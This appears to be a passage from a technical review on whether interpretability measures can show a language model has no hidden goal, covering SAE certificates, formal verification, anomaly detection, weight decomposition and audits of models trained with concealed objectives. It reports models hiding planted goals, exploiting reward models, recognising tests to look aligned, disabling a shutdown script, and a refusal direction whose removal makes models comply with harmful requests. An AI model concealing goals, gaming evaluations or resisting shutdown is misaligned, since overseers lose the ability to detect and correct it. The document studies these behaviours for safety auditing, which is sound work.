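*R*(*M*) is the loss of the intact model on all text from a given source. *R*(*h*_G) is the loss after splicing with only the features that were active in an earlier sample of text. The term ε is the average absolute change in loss from splicing, η is the share of new passages that need a feature from outside that sample, and Δ is the largest possible difference between two losses. A further correction covers sampling error, so the result holds with high probability for all text from the source, not just the test passages.

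At layer 30 of Llama-3-8B, the terms were 6.21, 0.92 and 0.05 bits (one bit is 0.69 nats). With 10,000 test passages, sampling error added about 0.75 bits, for a total of 7.92. The intact model's measured loss was 5.29 bits. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal call a certificate non-vacuous if it is below the loss of a uniform guess over the vocabulary, which is 16.97 bits for this model. This is a very weak standard, because a model that used only word frequencies would meet it.

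The certificate can also hold even when splicing changes the model considerably. At the same layer, the KL divergence was 1.11 bits (0.77 nats), nearly 40 million times the 2 × 10⁻⁸ nats derived above. The spliced model's most likely token matched the intact model's only 67 percent of the time.

The results were much worse in earlier layers. At layer 4, the most likely tokens matched less than 1 percent of the time, and at layers 4 to 16, no amount of test data could have brought the certificate below a uniform guess. The test itself may have worsened the results, because Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal kept only the 64 strongest features, even for SAEs not designed for that limit.

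More data would not make this method suitable for very small effects, because the correction for sampling error shrinks only with the square root of the number of passages. Reducing even one of its terms to 2 × 10⁻⁸ nats would take on the order of 10¹⁸ passages. The certificate is a useful check on whether an SAE belongs at a given layer, but it could easily miss a rare trigger. If the SAE gets one passage in 10,000 as wrong as possible, the average loss rises by less than 0.002 bits.

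### When the wording changes

An auditor who reads the features active on a request relies on a low average error and on the features staying about the same when someone rewords the request without changing its meaning. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this stability on five open models with 124 million to 2.6 billion parameters. They either replaced one word in a sentence with a synonym from the dictionary WordNet, replaced every content word before the word under study, or had a language model rephrase the whole sentence.

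They measured the overlap between the 20 most active features on the original sentence and on an adversarial input at each level of rewording. Their measure is the Jaccard index, the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either. Converted into shared features out of 20 and averaged over layers, the results are roughly:

| Model | Dictionary | One synonym | All content words | Full rephrasing |
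|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | SAE | 11 | 6 | 5 |
| GPT-2 | Transcoder | 18 | 15 | 14 |
| Gemma 2 2B | SAE | 18 | 15 | 14 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Transcoder | 15 | 10 | 9 |
| Gemma 3 1B | SAE | 16 | 13 | 12 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Transcoder | 16 | 12 | 11 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | SAE | 16 | 12 | 12 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Transcoder | 16 | 11 | 10 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | SAE | 13 | 9 | 7 |

Apart from the GPT-2 SAE, most dictionaries in the table keep about half or more of their top features, even after a full rephrasing. The GPT-2 SAE is the least stable in the table, and the 95 percent drop in overlap that the paper emphasizes is for its worst layer.

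Some of the change may also reflect real differences. WordNet synonyms don't always preserve the meaning, and the model can react to a new wording. GPT-2's predicted next token changed for 21 percent of the single-synonym versions, so even a dictionary that described GPT-2 perfectly would have to show some change. Features near the bottom of the top 20 can also drop out after a tiny change in strength.

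The paper's main example, which needs similar care, is the word "culture" in the request "Describe how someone could culture a sample using laboratory equipment available online." Four of the eight most active features in a Gemma 2 2B SAE had labels about biology, such as mold growth and cellular processes. After the attack, none of the four remained in the top eight, and an auditor who relied on them might have let the request through.

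The attack allowed only trivial rewordings, such as "somebody" for "someone". Ladner and Althoff searched the region of activation space spanned by these rewordings and found a point where the four features disappear, but that point may not correspond to any actual sentence. The example shows that a small change in the activation can hide the relevant labels, but not that a user could cause this change by choosing a different word.

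### Bounds that hold for every input in a region

Searching for bad inputs can prove only that the largest error is at least a certain size. To prove an upper limit, Ladner and Althoff used a formal verifier, a program that tracks a whole region of activations through a network at once.

The simplest version is interval arithmetic. Suppose a feature's input is the first number in the activation minus twice the second. If the first lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and the second between 0.1 and 0.3, the input must lie between 0.3 and 0.9. It is therefore positive for every activation in the region, including untested ones. A feature provably stays in the top 20 if fewer than 20 others could exceed its lowest value.

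For each layer, the verifier computed a guaranteed bound, δ, on the error in any coordinate of the reconstruction within the region. For the GPT-2 SAE at layer 1, δ was below 1, which is not obviously small, since adversarial inputs changed the model's own activations by similar amounts. The bounds grew in later layers. Looseness in the bounds does not fully explain this growth, because the largest errors found by direct search grew as well.

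Training an SAE for verification reduced the bound by about 90 percent at layer 6 of GPT-2. The new SAE also used about 14 features at a time, 81 percent fewer than before. But only two or three of the top 20 features provably stayed in place. Ladner and Althoff think GPT-2's own sensitivity to wording is a reasonable explanation for this low number. The abstract describes the overall result as restoring an interpretation that safety auditors can act on, which seems too strong.

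The main results are for GPT-2 (124 million parameters), although the method worked on individual layers of Llama 3.2 1B too. Nobody has yet used it to verify a whole model. A single proof covering all the layers would require every activation that one layer can produce from its verified region to fall inside the next layer's region. The verified regions are still too small for this, by a factor of five at layer 6 of GPT-2. Ladner and Althoff also point out that a faithful dictionary can still be incomplete if it has too few features to represent something unsafe.

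### Proofs that assume the worst about the remainder

The ablations used to score circuits replace the unexplained parts of a network with zeros, averages, or values from another input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues instead give those parts whatever values hurt the network's performance most. If the network still answers correctly, that proves it would do so with any other values there. A better explanation should allow a shorter proof, because it leaves fewer cases to check.

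They tested this on tiny transformers that read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Each has one layer, one attention head and about 8,300 parameters. The mechanism is easy to understand: the head attends about 3.4 times as strongly to a number as to the next smaller one, and copies what it attends to. Averaged over 151 trained models, the results were:

| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Proven accuracy |
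|---|---|---|
| Run the model on all 16.8 million inputs | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check each of the model's three paths separately | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the explanation of what each path does | 2 million | 70.2% |

The shortest of these proofs guarantees only 70 percent accuracy for models that are almost always right. That figure doesn't measure how complete the explanation is, because a proof has to allow for the possibility that the small values in all the unexplained parts combine in the most harmful way. For example, accuracy stayed at 99.9 percent when Gross and colleagues set to zero the part of the attention calculation that depends on position. That part seems to be irrelevant, and an ablation score would count it as unimportant, but the proof still has to allow for the harm its values could do.

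Gross and colleagues call this the problem of compounding structureless errors, and it gets worse as models get deeper. Suppose each of 36 layers adds an error of size 1 to the same output. If the errors are independent and as often positive as negative, they typically add up to about 6. In the worst case, they all have the same sign and add up to 36, before counting any amplification by later layers. A proof that can't rule out the worst case quickly becomes useless, even if the errors are harmless in practice.

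In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) compared four interpretability methods by criteria from the philosophy of science and considered compact proofs promising because they take many of these criteria into account. Compact proofs also avoid the arbitrary choice of an ablation baseline. But a frontier model has many millions of times more parameters than these transformers, and we don't know whether useful proofs exist for a model that large.

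### Estimates in place of proofs

One response is to seek the best estimate that the known facts support, rather than certainty. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a hypothetical algorithm for doing this. Given any mathematical expression and a list of arguments about it, the algorithm would return an estimate that reflects those arguments.

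Their running example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of the numbers from 101 to 120. With no further information, each digit averages 4.5, so the estimate is 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises it to 90.5. Given proofs for all twenty digits, the estimator returns the true value, 78.

Such an estimator would treat two parts of an expression as independent unless an argument connects them. It would estimate the combined error of the 36 layers at about 6 rather than 36, which avoids the main difficulty with compact proofs. In an audit, though, assuming independence is a weakness. If many small parts of the remainder work together toward a goal, the estimate will understate their combined effect until somebody supplies an argument that connects them.

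Nobody has built a general estimator of this kind. Christiano and colleagues propose that it should not be able to predict its own errors, since it could otherwise correct them. They found that even this modest requirement can be very hard to meet. Computing an accurate linear estimator for the expected product of several correlated normal variables is #P-hard, so an efficient method almost certainly doesn't exist. They discuss neural networks as a potential application.

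In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) hope to show that fine detail can be ignored because its influence fades. They take the idea from renormalization, a set of physics methods for describing a system at increasingly coarse scales. As the description becomes coarser, some quantities matter more and others less, and those that matter less can be left out with a known error. A similar result for neural networks would bound the influence of whatever a dictionary discards.

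This research agenda does not yet provide a guarantee for a trained language model. According to the agenda, the framework should support guarantees, "or at least diagnostics". It is also unclear what scale means inside a language model. It could be, for example, context length or the strength of different patterns in the activations.

The effects of SAE errors don't always fade in later layers. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal tracked them through Llama-3-8B and found that errors introduced at layers 4 and 8 grew sharply within one or two layers and ended with a KL divergence of more than 11 bits, whereas errors introduced at layers 24 to 30 grew little.

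### Flagging unusual inputs

Mechanistic anomaly detection requires no explanation of the network. A researcher records the network's internal activity on trusted inputs, and a detector flags any new input that produces unusual activity. Unlike a completeness score, the detector runs while the network is in use, so it could catch a rare trigger the first time it occurs, even if no test set contained it.

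Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested many anomaly detectors on language models with deliberately introduced quirks in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. Some detectors separated normal from anomalous inputs very well on particular tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. The researchers think the technique may be useful in low-stakes settings but needs further advances before anyone relies on it in high-stakes ones.

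Rare triggers also make false alarms a problem. If a detector catches every letter on which the insurer's hidden direction is active and wrongly flags only 1 percent of the others, it will produce about 100 false alarms for every real case. An investigator then has to find the real case among them.

Monitoring the remainder would detect the hidden direction perfectly in the insurer's network, because the remainder changes only when that direction is active. In real models, SAEs leave a sizable share of the activation unexplained on nearly every token, so a small additional component may not stand out. A detector would have to learn what the ordinary remainder looks like, and that would already include the effects of any goal that acts on most inputs.

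### Accounting for all the weights

Parameter decomposition divides up the network's weights instead of its activations. The weights that respond to a rare trigger are in the network even if the trigger never occurs in the text a researcher uses. An SAE trained on that text has no examples of the trigger from which to learn the corresponding direction, but a decomposition of the weights must include those weights in one or more of its components.

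Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They write each weight matrix *W* approximately as a sum of many simple pieces, called subcomponents:

$$W\approx\sum_c U_c V_c^{\top}$$

Each subcomponent responds to one input direction, *V*_c, and writes to one output direction, *U*_c. The matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so they can separate mechanisms that share dimensions. Training aims for only a few subcomponents to be needed on any one input.

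Each matrix also has a Δ-component, which is the difference between the original weights and the sum of the other subcomponents. Adding it gives the original weights exactly, however good or bad the explanation is, just as error nodes guarantee that an attribution graph matches the model's output. The quality of the explanation depends on how much the network relies on the Δ-components and on subcomponents that nobody understands.

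The most important change from earlier versions is how training tests whether a subcomponent is needed. If a set of subcomponents explains the output on some input, removing any combination of the others should leave that output unchanged. Suppose there are 100 supposedly unneeded subcomponents, and half raise a logit by 0.1 each while the rest lower it by 0.1 each. Removing all of them changes nothing, because their effects cancel. Removing a random half typically changes the logit by about 0.5, but an adversary who removes only the 50 that raise it lowers it by 5.

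The previous method used random removals, and Bushnaq and colleagues note that nobody had checked whether its results held up under adversarial ones. Their method trains against removals chosen to do as much damage as possible. In a forum post about *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, they report that this training was important for finding which subcomponents affect the output, and that this casts some doubt on subnetworks found in other ways. The same concern applies to most of the circuits described earlier, because ablating everything outside a circuit in a single fixed way can hide effects that cancel each other out.

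Adversarial training still doesn't prove that a decomposition is robust. It can only approximate a check of every possible combination of removals, and it doesn't search over inputs. A decomposition could be robust on all of the training text and fail on a trigger that the text doesn't contain.

The method also covers attention, which attribution graphs built from transcoders treat as fixed. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed the attention weights and found subcomponents with specific roles, many spread over several heads. For example, one interaction detects the word "it" followed by a form of "to be". They also changed the model's predictions of emotions by editing the weights by hand, which is a stronger test than reading labels.

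Of the four families of methods that Shi and colleagues distinguish, only one divides the trained weights themselves, and it has so far been limited to small models. One commenter on the *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* post suspected that this method would struggle to separate circuits in the same layer that are all active on every token, because it relies on differences in when they are needed. The weights for a rare trigger, by contrast, may end up in their own subcomponent, but if that subcomponent is never needed on the available text, there are no examples to label it from.

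## Whether any threshold rules out an unrecognized goal

None of the scores, bounds or detectors described so far can show that a large language model has no hidden goal. Researchers disagree about whether better coverage would change this. Some want a complete list of features because they see no other way to be sure. Others think no percentage of coverage could be enough, or that a goal worth worrying about would leave visible traces long before the list was complete. Some would rather stop measuring coverage and test what interpretability can do on practical tasks.

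### A complete list of features

The argument for near-total coverage is that a claim like "This network has no feature for deceiving its users" is about every feature, so checking most of them doesn't rule out an exception. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, saw enumerating all of a model's features as the most promising way to show that the model won't do certain harmful things. This plan became known as enumerative safety. Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, likewise presented the work on superposition as a foundation for larger aims. A complete list of features could reveal a goal that nobody had thought of, whereas an auditor using a probe or a behavioral test has to suspect something first.

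Even with a complete list of features, an auditor would have a lot left to do. A model needs a deception feature to follow a detective novel, so finding one is not alarming in itself. The auditor would have to find out which other computations the feature influences. The largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million features, which form about 580 trillion pairs. Checking the labels alone would be hard, because a screening program that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless features would leave about 3,400 for people to investigate.

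A list of 99 percent of a model's features is also much weaker evidence against an unrecognized goal than it sounds. Dictionaries mostly miss rare features, as Olah's argument about coffee shops suggests, and a goal that the model seldom acts on would probably have a rare feature. If such a goal has one feature of its own, the chance that the list omits it is probably higher than the 1 percent it would be if the missing features were a random sample.

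This plan depends on the share of the model's features that the dictionary contains, which none of the usual scores measures. In experiments by Korznikov and colleagues on artificial activations, a dictionary with only 7 percent of the true features explained about 71 percent of the variance.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 trying to improve these scores. In 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* said that a perfect reconstruction would be wonderful but seems unrealistic. The team could not say what anyone could conclude from a lower but nonzero error, and they saw no sign that the error was going away.

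### A small direction can control a large behavior

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi and colleagues found that whether a chat model refuses a harmful request depends largely on one direction in its activations. When they removed each activation's component along that direction, the models complied with requests they would normally refuse. Google DeepMind, whose researchers contributed to the paper, uses this finding as an example of a claim about a mechanism that predicts the effect of an intervention.

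A direction like this can account for very little of the variance. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, the average direction holds about 0.02 percent of the variance, so a dictionary could omit the direction for refusal and still explain more than 99.9 percent. Even if refusal depended on five directions of average size, they would together hold only about 0.1 percent. Loss recovered would also hardly change if it were measured on ordinary web pages, which contain few requests for a chat model to refuse.

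A direction can strongly affect behavior while accounting for an arbitrarily small share of the variance. For example, a direction might account for 1 percent. Shrinking everything the network writes along it by a factor of ten, and multiplying by ten the weights later layers use to read it, would cut that share to about 0.01 percent without changing the outputs. (In transformers, the outputs would match only approximately, because transformers rescale their activations between layers.) So no threshold for variance explained below 100 percent can rule out an unrecognized goal in every possible network. Training may not produce networks this extreme, but the J-space experiment found a milder mismatch between variance and effect in a real one.

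A small enough KL divergence does limit what the unexplained remainder can do on inputs like those tested, so for this measure the claim that no percentage can be enough is slightly too strong. But typical dictionaries have much larger divergences than that, and the limit doesn't apply to a goal that the dictionary captures but labels wrongly.

The finding about refusal is also encouraging. Directions that account for little of the variance are hard to find mainly when researchers don't know what to compare. Arditi and colleagues knew which behavior they wanted to explain, so they could find the refusal direction without a dictionary, by comparing the model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests.

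### Traces in the explained part

A goal that shapes much of what a model does is very unlikely to consist of one isolated direction. Suppose a model has the goal of winning business for a particular company. It has to detect when a conversation touches on the company's products, represent what competitors sell, and choose words that favor one product over another. It probably does this with features that it also uses for other purposes, and many of those will already be in the dictionary. An auditor might therefore detect the goal even if the dictionary covers only part of the model's computation.

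Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher who worked on *Sparse Feature Circuits*, takes a similar view of interpretability in general. He doubts that exhaustive, highly accurate explanations are worth much more than vague ones, and expects that if interpretability will ever be useful, vague interpretability should already be useful.

A simple calculation supports part of this. Suppose a goal relies on five features, and the dictionary contains each of them with a probability of 65 percent, independently of the others. The chance that it contains at least one is 1 − 0.35⁵, or 99.5 percent. But the auditor also has to recognize the feature as a sign of something wrong, and most of these features will have harmless labels, such as "brand names" or "comparisons between products". If *c* is the chance that the dictionary contains a feature, *r* the chance that the auditor recognizes its significance,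 and *k* the number of features, then

$$P(\text{goal found})=1-(1-cr)^k$$

| Chance that a feature is in the dictionary | Chance that the auditor recognizes it | Chance of finding a goal with five features |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 100% | 99.5% |
| 65% | 5% | 15% |
| 100% | 5% | 23% |
| 65% | 10% | 29% |

With these numbers, completing the dictionary helps less than doubling the auditor's ability to recognize the features already in it. Assuming independence is also optimistic, because the dictionary may well miss all five features together if they are rare for the same reason.

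Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, tested whether a secret that a model uses can also be detected in its activations. They trained one kind of model to give hints about a secret word, another to follow instructions hidden in an encoded string, and a third to answer as though it knew the user's gender. They trained all three to keep the secret when asked. A smaller language model then tried to guess the secret from a single exchange. In some trials it also received SAE features from the secret-keeping model, or words from the logit lens, a method that converts activations in the middle of a model directly into predictions of the next token.

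On ordinary prompts, this extra information substantially improved the guesses in most settings. The same information taken from the model before it was trained on the secret barely helped, so the improvement came from the planted secret. Lists of words helped more than descriptions of features, which tended to be too broad to identify a specific secret.

The traces were much less reliable when the auditor asked about the secret directly. A model can refuse such a question without using the secret, so its activations may contain no trace of it. Direct questions still worked well when the auditor wrote the first words of the answer, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue. This and a related trick succeeded more than 90 percent of the time in two of the three settings, without access to the model's internals.

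The method of planting the secret also affected the results. In an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained the secret-word and user-gender models without any unrelated conversations. This biased the activations toward the secret and, for the secret word, made the internal methods look unrealistically good. The later version used ten unrelated training examples for every example involving the secret.

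### Audits of models with planted goals

The best-known test of this kind used human auditors. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers trained a model to exploit errors in reward models, the systems that grade a model's answers during training, and to conceal this objective. Four teams who knew nothing about the objective then investigated the model, and three found the objective. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only talk to it.

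The successful teams used SAE features, but they also searched the training data and tried to provoke the model into revealing its objective, so it is hard to tell how much the features contributed. Marks, who led the study, later noted that searching the training data by meaning was a good alternative to SAEs. He took this as evidence that interpretability as a whole was less necessary for the task than he had thought. Google DeepMind point out that a small fraction of the data consisted of obviously suspicious documents used to instill the objective. Some of the solutions therefore amounted to a sophisticated search for those documents. If a goal arose by accident, such documents might not exist.

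Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* repeated the audit in 2025 with language models as the auditors, which allowed many independent attempts. A single agent found the objective 13 percent of the time, and often failed because it fixated on an early hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the rate to 42 percent. Interpretability tools and searches of the training data were both key to success. These rates may be too high, because the researchers used this audit while developing the agents.

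We can't learn much about other goals from one model with one objective. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore planted 14 behaviors in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, producing 56 models. They taught each behavior through either example conversations or documents describing it, then used a weaker or a stronger method to train the model not to confess. Some behaviors are closer to habits than to goals, such as flattering the user or becoming more cheerful as a conversation continues. Others better fit the definition of an unrecognized goal, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests or an attempt to make users emotionally attached.

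The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model and, in most configurations, use one extra tool. With chat alone, it identified the behavior in 35.5 percent of runs. The three best tools raised this to between 52 and 58 percent. They used another language model to write many varied prompts and gave the agent the audited model's replies, without using the audited model's internals. SAEs helped little on any of the four kinds of model. On average, the five tools that used the model's internals helped only with models that had learned the behavior from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training, they made the agent slightly worse.

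In two cases, Sheshadri and colleagues describe what happened in more detail. One group of models was skeptical of AI regulation whenever specific legislation came up. In one configuration, the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with SAE features, because features for regulation and criticism of government suggested the right questions. (Two of the prompting tools did even better, with 15 of 16.)

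In the other case, models cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that works only for the test cases. The SAE returned a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is closely related to the cheating. The agents saw it and asked general questions about puzzles and code, but did not ask the question that would have exposed the cheating. The dictionary contained a relevant feature with a reasonable label, so better coverage was not what the agents needed most.

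This evidence could understate or overstate how easily an auditor would find an unrecognized goal using the SAE. The SAE was trained on the original Llama model, so it could not learn features that the planted behavior created, and a more capable agent would probably make better use of the features it did learn. On the other hand, training a model on one narrow behavior may leave unusually clear traces, and a goal that developed gradually in ordinary training would then be harder to find. A run also counted as a success if any of the agent's ten guesses was right, as judged by a program that had the answer, and a real auditor would have no answer to check the guesses against.

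### What a failed probe says about completeness

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran experiments on harmful requests and found that a classifier using only a few SAE features held up worse on new kinds of request than a linear probe on the whole activation. They had reasonably expected the classifier to hold up well, because using so few features should make it depend on the concepts that matter and ignore accidental patterns. Other groups had also reported disappointing results when they used SAEs to steer models or remove knowledge from them. The DeepMind team concluded that SAEs were unlikely to transform the field and gave them a lower priority.

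The team did find one good use for SAEs in the same project. The features revealed accidental formatting differences between the harmful and harmless examples, such as whether a request ended in a bracket, though the team thought they could have found these without SAEs. They removed the differences before comparing the methods, which slightly favored the linear probe because it might otherwise have learned them.

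In a public exchange about the results, a member of the team argued that a complete decomposition into crisp concepts should have done better. Marks replied that the experiment didn't test completeness, because even if a dictionary perfectly divided all of the activations into understandable features, a classifier restricted to a few of them might not generalize better than an ordinary probe.

An example shows why he is right. Suppose a perfect dictionary has 50 features for different kinds of harm, such as fraud, poison and stalking, but none for harm in general. A classifier limited to 20 features must ignore 30 kinds of harm, so it will fail on new requests that involve them. A linear probe can use all 50. Now suppose another dictionary omits most of the activation but has one clean feature for harmful intent. The 20-feature classifier would do very well with this dictionary.

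The team replied that harmful intent is something people want to detect, so a method that does worse than a simple probe has a problem whatever the reason. They also stressed that many results had changed their minds, not just this one. Marks accepted several of these as reasons to doubt SAEs, including poor reconstruction and features without a clear meaning. But he thought that when a method unrelated to interpretability wins, the result should lower expectations for interpretability in general. He thinks a fairer test would let a person decide from the labels which features a classifier may use, as in the experiment on professors and nurses.

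Part of the DeepMind study does bear on completeness. The probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction could use every feature but still did somewhat worse on new requests, so the limit Marks objected to doesn't explain the difference.

Marks estimates that only about 35 percent of interpretability's expected value comes from discovering problems nobody anticipated. He expects more from cases where people know what they are worried about but can't collect examples that isolate it, such as whether a model reports its own beliefs or its user's. One participant in the discussion doubted that such cases would be common if researchers put enough effort into creating the examples. Marks's distinction matters for an unrecognized goal because success at removing a known problem is weak evidence about the chance of discovering an unknown one.

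### Results on tasks instead of coverage

Google DeepMind now recommends judging all interpretability research, including attempts to reverse-engineer whole networks, by its results on tasks. It advises researchers to choose a goal that matters for safety, find a task on current models that stands in for it, and try the simplest methods first. One of its examples is extracting a planted goal from a model.

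Their main example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The rate of misaligned behavior on existing tests had fallen to 0 percent because the model had become much better at recognizing tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them. Researchers computed a direction for this recognition by comparing the model's activations on a pair of prompts. When they subtracted it while the model ran, the rate rose to about 8 percent. SAEs did no better than this simple method, and the researchers understood very little of the model's computation.

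An obvious alternative explanation is that the direction itself contains something related to misconduct, so subtracting it caused behavior the model would never show otherwise. The DeepMind team considers this unlikely but says researchers have to check for it. Whichever explanation is right, discovering the problem with the tests would not have required a higher completeness score.

Sometimes a suspected goal turns out not to exist. The DeepMind team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down before it had finished a series of math problems. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused by two conflicting instructions. When the researchers made clear in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. This tested the suspected goal directly, because a drive for self-preservation should have led the model to resist in at least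 some of those cases. In later work by another group, some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted shutdown after a similar clarification.

Somebody has to choose the tasks, and success at finding planted goals shows only that a method finds the kinds of goals researchers think to plant. The DeepMind team warns about this problem. A lie detector that responds only to explicit statements such as "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a test and still miss strategic deception. Enumeration was attractive because it seemed to avoid this problem, and judging methods by tasks brings it back. Task results are therefore better evidence of usefulness than coverage is, but neither shows that a goal is absent.

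### What developers can conclude from an audit

Developers already test their auditing methods on planted problems. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) ran Anthropic's production audit on three models trained to sabotage the company and two benign ones. A person working with an automated agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither benign model. The researchers had not trained the saboteurs to conceal their actions, and they limit their conclusion to overt sabotage by current Claude models.

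Three successes are also very few. A method that catches only 37 percent of such saboteurs would still catch all three about one time in 20. Any of these detection rates would also be too high for a model that could recognize monitoring and adapt to it.

Still, a detection rate has an advantage over a coverage figure, because it can tell the developer how much a clean audit should reduce concern. If *p* is the probability of a hidden goal before the audit and *d* is the chance that the audit would find it, then the probability after an audit that finds nothing is

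$$\frac{p(1-d)}{1-pd}$$

assuming the audit never raises a false alarm. With *p* at 10 percent and *d* at 58 percent, the rate for the best tool in *AuditBench*, a clean audit lowers the probability to about 4.5 percent. With *d* at 22 percent, the average rate across tools for the hardest models in that benchmark, it falls only to 8 percent.

There is no comparable formula for variance explained. A developer could report in a system card, the document that describes a model's tests at release, that its dictionary explains 90 percent of the variance. A safety case, a structured argument that a model is safe enough to use, could require 95 percent for release. Neither number would support a conclusion about hidden goals unless the developer also knew how often an audit at that level misses one. Barez and colleagues include false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the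 risks of using interpretability for safety, and a threshold set without knowing that miss rate would encourage such confidence.

### How to calibrate a completeness score

To measure the missing relationship, researchers could plant many known goals in copies of a model and train several dictionaries on each copy, from very incomplete to nearly complete. Auditors who don't know the goals would read the labels and mark any features that looked suspicious. The researchers would then measure how much of each goal's computation lies in the marked features, in features with wrong or harmless labels, and in the remainder.

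Suppose the altered model pursues its goal in 80 of 100 test situations. Researchers could run the original model on the same inputs and swap its values into the altered model, one part at a time.

| Parts replaced with the original model's values | Situations in which the model pursues the goal |
|---|---|
| None | 80 |
| Remainder | 60 |
| Remainder and marked features | 45 |
| Remainder and all features | 0 |

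The remainder accounts for 20 of the 80 situations, or 25 percent, and the marked features for 15, or 19 percent. The other 45, or 56 percent, depend on features that looked harmless to the auditors. A more complete dictionary might move part of the remainder's 25 percent into features, but it would not by itself reduce the 56 percent. The shares can depend on the order of the swaps, so the researchers should average over every order, as ConceptSHAP does for concepts.

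Repeating this for many goals would show how the share of missed goals changes as the completeness score rises. A useful threshold exists if that share falls close to zero above some score for every type of goal. If the share levels off at, say, 30 percent because that many goals are represented by concepts with harmless labels, no score is high enough. Researchers would have to repeat the test for each kind of score, since a dictionary can do well on loss recovered and badly on variance explained. They should also include goals the model rarely pursues, and unaltered models to measure false alarms.

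To be 95 percent confident that auditors miss fewer than 1 percent of goals at a given score, researchers would need to test them on about 300 different goals without a single miss. With only the 14 behaviors in *AuditBench*, a perfect result would still be compatible with auditors missing up to 19 percent.

*AuditBench* provides some of what this calibration study needs, including altered models, a way to make more of them, and an automated auditor. But its main experiment compares tools, so the study would still have to compare dictionaries of different completeness and trace where each behavior is computed.

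Its results also suggest that any threshold would depend on how the researchers planted the goals. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 percent of runs on the easiest kind of model, which had learned its behavior from documents and had the weaker training against confessing to it. The rate was 22.2 percent on the hardest kind, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training. Sheshadri and colleagues say we don't know which kind best represents how hard future models will be to audit, so a threshold that looked safe for one kind could be much too low for a goal that nobody planted.
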